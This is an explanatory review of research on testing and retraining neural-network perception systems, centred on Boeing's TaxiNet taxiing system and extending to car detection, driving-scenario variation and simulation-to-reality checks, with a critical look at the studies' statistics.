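*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes the repair of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing plane by camera. The researchers searched for failures in a flight simulator, worked out what caused them and retrained the network. Unlike the researchers who retrained the bicycle detector, they then checked which failures remained under each condition. The plane met its requirement in 55% of runs before the repair and in 86% after the most successful retraining.

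### The taxiing system and its scenario

TaxiNet's camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, a neural network estimates how far the plane is from the runway's centreline and how far its heading deviates from the line. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In most tests the plane could start up to 8 metres away, so the researchers gave it ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres. It then had to stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

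They described the possible situations in Scenic, a programming language in which a program defines a probability distribution over scenes. Each scene had six settings:

- The time of day was anywhere from 6 am to 6 pm.
- Two-thirds of scenes were dry, with any of six cloud types. The rest had 25–100% rain and clouds that can produce it. (The simulator, X-Plane, seemed not to draw rain below about 25%.)
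- The plane started anywhere along the first 2,000 metres of the runway, up to 8 metres to either side of the line and turned up to 30 degrees away from it.

Boeing did not tell the Berkeley testers which images it had used for training, so they couldn't guess where the gaps in the training data were. They later learned the details, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments. The published numbers are for this copy.

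VerifAI, the toolkit that ran the tests, samples a scene, simulates it and records the settings and the run's robustness in an error table. For this requirement, it takes each moment in the first ten seconds, finds the plane's largest distance from the line at or after that moment, and subtracts it from 1.5. The robustness is the largest of these values. For example, a plane that starts 6 metres away, is 0.8 metres away after ten seconds and never strays more than 1 metre afterwards has a robustness of 0.5. If it instead drifts out to 4 metres later, the robustness is −2.5.

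### Finding the causes

The plane met the requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway completely in 9.1%. With so many failures and only six settings, the researchers didn't need clustering. They plotted robustness against one setting at a time and found three patterns.

In the early morning, the plane consistently failed to follow the line, while almost every run in the late morning succeeded. Between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, it veered off completely, with a median robustness of about −30. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and in the camera images the centreline and edge markings are obscured there.

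The third pattern was harder to explain. At 8 am, the network did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. The network did very well at noon, so too much light couldn't be the reason. Comparing images, the researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter.

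They tested this explanation by fixing the plane's starting position, setting a clear sky and varying only the time of day. They chose the times with a Halton sequence, which fills a range evenly. For a day from 6 am to 6 pm, such a sequence might start with noon, 9 am, 3 pm, 7:30 am and 1:30 pm. They ran the test once with shadows and once without. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

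Only the shadow differed between the two tests, so the comparison resembles the image studies with planted causes, except that the researchers removed a suspected cause instead of adding a known one. They tested only one starting position, so the size of the effect elsewhere on the runway is less certain. They attributed the early-morning failures to dim light and the intersection failures to obscured markings, based on the plots, images and map. Both explanations are plausible, but the colour and direction of the light also change at dawn. Brightening the morning images, or painting the missing markings onto the intersection, would have tested these causes as directly as removing the shadow tested its effect.

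To find which part of the system was at fault, the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and repeated the failing runs. The plane then met the requirement every time, so the network's estimates had caused all the failures. These failures were therefore all avoidable, unlike many of the collisions at the simulated crosswalk.

All three conditions can be observed outside the simulator. Maps show where runways cross, and weather records show how often afternoons are clear. An engineer could therefore estimate how often a plane would meet each condition, although the shadow's position also depends on the runway's direction.

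### Retraining and the remaining failures

The researchers trained three new networks from scratch, each on as many images as the original.

| Network | Where the training images came from | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's selection | 55% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | The same program, sampled evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
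| Specialised | Half from 1,200–1,600 metres, 35% from the first 400 metres | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the gain came from the generic network, whose training images covered the whole range of lighting, weather and positions and were not chosen to target any of the three causes. The retrained network performed consistently throughout the day and under each type of cloud, so the early-morning and shadow failures were gone. The original training images probably covered these conditions poorly, and a broader selection would have helped even if nobody had discovered the shadow.

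The difference between 82% and 83% could be due to chance if each network had about 4,000 test runs, as the generic one did. The drop from 3.9% to 0.6% in runs that left the runway is far too large to be due to chance.

The diagnosis mattered more at the intersection, which neither the generic nor the Halton network could handle. The specialised network rarely left the runway there, but it typically strayed several metres from the line, which breaks the requirement. It did worse than the other two retrained networks over the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues suggest that further improvement might require larger training sets.

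The intersection can't explain all of the remaining failures, which occur in 14% of runs. Only 7.5% of runs start between 1,350 and 1,500 metres, so even if all of these failed, nearly half of the remaining failures would have started elsewhere. The start of the runway was also a weak spot after the first retraining, which is why the specialised training set included so many images from there. The researchers had traced other failures in the original network to starting at an extreme angle or far from the line. They describe a 14% failure rate as clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

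They also tried to improve the generic network, which met the requirement in 82% of runs, by training it further on its existing images plus 20% more. The figure rose to 85% when the extra images came from random scenes, stayed at 82% when they came from scenes that a search had identified as likely to fail, and fell to 73% when they all showed the intersection. Extra training on a known weakness can therefore make a system worse overall.

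### Adding misread images to the training set

An earlier study had found that training on failures does help. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, worked with a network that detects cars in images. Their method is the origin of VerifAI's error tables, and *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes the toolkit, includes the method as a way to retrain networks. It works as follows:

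1. A program chooses settings for a picture, such as the road, the car models, their positions and the brightness. There are 14 settings in all.
2. It assembles the picture from 35 backgrounds and 36 car models. It knows where it placed each car, so nobody has to label the picture.
3. The network looks for the cars. The picture counts as misread if precision (the share of detections that are correct) or recall (the share of cars detected) is below 0.75.
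4. The program adds each misread picture to a collection for retraining and its settings to the error table.

The table also has columns for features that the program doesn't set directly, such as the colour of a car. For unordered features like these, the program looks for the combinations that occur most often. Among 500 misread pictures, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. Dreossi and colleagues explain these errors by saying that the network "does not detect white cars driving away from us in forest roads".

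That is weak evidence, since the combination covers only 2.6% of the misread pictures and the table contains no correctly read ones. If the combination were equally common among those, it would have nothing to do with the failures. The analysis of ordered features, such as brightness, has the same weakness. It uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the misread pictures vary most, but a setting can vary a lot just because the program chose it from a wide range. The paper also contradicts itself about what the result means. It first says that a large value marks a setting that makes no difference, but later concludes from large values that the network is sensitive to the position of the first car, brightness and contrast.

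The table was still useful for finding more failures. In 10,000 attempts, a search restricted to the common features found 329 misread pictures, compared with 103 for random sampling and 287 for a Halton sequence.

The original training set for the retraining experiments had 1,500 pictures. The table below shows how each retrained network performed on a mixture of pictures that the original network had misread.

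| Pictures added for retraining | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.641 | 0.763 |
| 750 cropped, flipped or blurred copies | 0.699 | 0.814 |
| 750 misread, found by random sampling | 0.770 | 0.882 |
| 750 misread, found with a Halton sequence | 0.798 | 0.883 |
| 750 misread, found by the cross-entropy method | 0.784 | 0.787 |
| 250 misread, found using the error table | 0.766 | 0.881 |

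Retraining on misread pictures helped more than retraining on altered copies, and 250 pictures chosen with the error table helped about as much as 750 found at random. But the test is biased in favour of every retrained network, because it uses pictures that the original network misread. Even a second network trained on the same data as the original would probably do better on them. Retraining on altered copies is the fairer baseline, and the best method beat it by about 0.10 in precision and 0.07 in recall.

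### Searching again after each repair

Dreossi and colleagues then repeated the searching and retraining. The table shows the precision of the best network after each round, on ordinary test pictures and on the new failures each search found.

| Network | Ordinary pictures | Failures from search 1 | Failures from search 2 | Failures from search 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.985 | 0.696 | | |
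| After round 1 | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.592 | |
| After round 2 | 0.990 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.531 |
| After round 3 | 0.997 | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.879 |

Each retraining fixed many of the failures from the latest search, but the next search always found new ones. The first three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat the growing search time as an informal measure of increasing assurance. This is reasonable if the same search method runs at the same speed each time, although a random search can miss a small region of failures in every round.

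The last row shows that in the third round, the network became slightly worse on the failures from the first two searches, even though its accuracy on ordinary pictures rose. The other three networks trained in that round, with different numbers of added pictures, declined more on those failures. A tester who looked only at ordinary pictures would have missed this decline.

One of the checks a repair needs is a test of the repaired system on newly generated scenes that meet the failure condition. If the system passes in all of 300 such scenes, its failure rate under that condition is below 1% with 95% confidence. The retraining studies of in-car cameras lacked this check. The taxiing study comes closer, since it plotted thousands of new runs by time of day, cloud type and position on the runway.

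Engineers also have to search again, because the old failures don't show what else might go wrong. The taxiing team did this for the generic network with the cross-entropy method. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler was choosing starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 metres 79% of the time, between 1,200 and 1,400 metres 16% of the time, and in the first 200 metres 5% of the time. It had found the intersection and the start of the runway, though the researchers had not pointed it to either. But a sampler that concentrates on the most common failures will miss rare ones.

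Finally, engineers have to check for new failures in scenes that used to pass. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), which also studies TaxiNet, points out that retraining can introduce new failure modes, so engineers have to repeat it until the system is safe enough. Overall pass rates can hide such failures. TaxiNet's rate would have risen from 55% to 82% whether none of the 18% of scenes that still fail had passed before or all of them had. Running the old and new networks on the same scenes and counting those that went from passing to failing would show how many failures are new.

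*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) provides a further check, using a search method that doesn't depend on random sampling. It divides a 150-metre stretch of runway into a grid of about a million combinations of position and heading, generates the camera image for each one and records how TaxiNet would steer. It then calculates every starting point in the grid from which the plane would eventually leave the runway, and does the same for a network that makes no errors. The failures that only TaxiNet produced were concentrated near the runway's edges, where the camera sees only a small part of the runway if the plane points away from the centre. This agrees with the other group's finding that extreme angles and distances cause failures. The analysis covered only one stretch of one runway in the morning.

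### Variations on one failure

New scenes that meet a given condition are easy to generate when the condition is a time of day or a position on a runway, but harder when it involves several road users. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that varies one failing drive while trying to keep the presumed cause. A language model reads the scene and the logs and describes the cause, for example that another road user blocks the car's route and the car doesn't avoid it. It then suggests changes to the weather, the route or the other road users. A conventional program turns each suggestion into a scene and runs it with Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator.

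Cao and colleagues started from 30 failing drives. Six language models each used Bug2Scenario to create two new scenes per drive, 360 in all. For comparison, the same models each created one scene per drive, 180 in all, from only a summary of the drive and the type of failure, such as "collision". To compare equal numbers, the researchers used only the first scene from each Bug2Scenario pair. A program first sorted the results, and two doctoral students took part in a review of both sets of 180 scenes.

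| Result | Bug2Scenario | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Automatic sorting* | | |
| Possibly the same cause | 84 | 72 |
| Different failure | 10 | 15 |
| No failure, or incomplete run | 78 | 87 |
| Invalid scene or crash | 8 | 6 |
| *Manual review* | | |
| Same cause | 65 | 53 |
| Partly the same, or borderline | 34 | 27 |
| Not the same | 81 | 100 |

Only 36% of Bug2Scenario's 180 scenes clearly kept the cause, compared with 29% in the comparison, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.104). If borderline scenes count too, the figures are 55% and 44%, and the difference is significant (p = 0.011). Both tests treat the 180 pairs of scenes as independent, although six pairs come from each original drive, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values suggest. The tool did worst on drives that involved a collision, where only 11% of variations clearly kept the cause,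 about 4 percentage points fewer than in the comparison.

The automatic sorting also disagreed with the manual review. The program marked 84 scenes as possible matches, while the reviewers counted 99 as the same or borderline, so at least 15 of the reviewers' scenes were not among the program's. In some borderline scenes, the dangerous interaction may still occur without ending in a violation. These scenes can help an engineer find the limits of a condition, but they are poor tests of a repair because the system already passes them. Nine of the 30 drives had no variation that clearly kept the cause. Further attempts, in which a model received the earlier results, produced such a variation for three of the nine.

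Cao and colleagues intend such scenes for re-testing a driving system after a software change, but they didn't test a repair. The cause is also only presumed, because they didn't remove the blocking road user to see whether the failure disappeared, as the taxiing team did with the shadow.

People can disagree about a cause even when they know the repair. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, used language models to explain 12 incidents with driverless mining trucks. Two experts compared the three best explanations for each incident with the known fix. One expert accepted at least one explanation for nine incidents, and the other for only four. A label such as "same cause" therefore needs more than one judge, and a study should report how often the judges agree.

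### Rebuilding simulated failures

A repair is wasted if the condition it addresses causes failures only in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, notes that such false alarms lead engineers to work on quirks of the simulator instead of defects in the system. The taxiing team ran its tests in X-Plane, and although the runway intersection is on the airport map, a real camera image of it, or of the plane's shadow, might affect the network differently.

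In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), who include some of the same researchers, used these tools to compare simulation with a test track in California. They built a virtual copy of the track and simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They then repeated selected runs on the real track with a pedestrian dummy. Five of the eight runs based on simulated failures (62.5%) were unsafe, including one collision, while 93.3% of the runs based on safe simulations were safe. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing tests, but with only eight runs based on failures, the true share of failures that carry over to the track could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths.

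For images, rebuilding a scene takes less effort. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. Their search varied the driver, the luggage, the lighting and other features of a computer-generated scene. They rebuilt 53 of these scenes in a real car with three volunteers and a baby doll, and this took up to six hours. Three people who had not helped to develop the tool compared each photo with the original image and judged, by majority vote, that all 53 pairs showed the same scene.

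The researchers gave both versions to a BMW prototype and compared its answers on 12 features. The answers were both right or both wrong in 89% of cases, a figure they call the validity rate. They conclude that failures found in simulation largely carry over to reality.

The 89% agreement doesn't establish this, because the 53 scenes included passing tests as well as failing ones, and most of the answers may have been right in both versions. With 12 features per scene, there are up to 636 pairs of answers, so about 70 disagreed. If the prototype gave about 60 wrong answers on the generated images, it could have answered correctly in every one of those cases on the photos, and the agreement could still be 89%. The relevant figure is the share of wrong answers on generated images that were also wrong on the photos. The researchers sorted the answers into the categories needed to calculate it,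 but report only the overall rate.

The disagreements mostly involved a few features. The prototype's answers about the driver's gender, emotion and phone differed in only about 2% of cases. It had more trouble with luggage in the back, which the front seats partly hide, and with a seat belt over a black shirt. The researchers suspect that a black belt is easier to overlook in the generated images because its colour is so close to the shirt's. If so, some of the seat-belt failures are false alarms, and retraining on them would mainly teach the model to read generated images. Using a neural network to make the generated images look more like photos increased the agreement by 2.6%.
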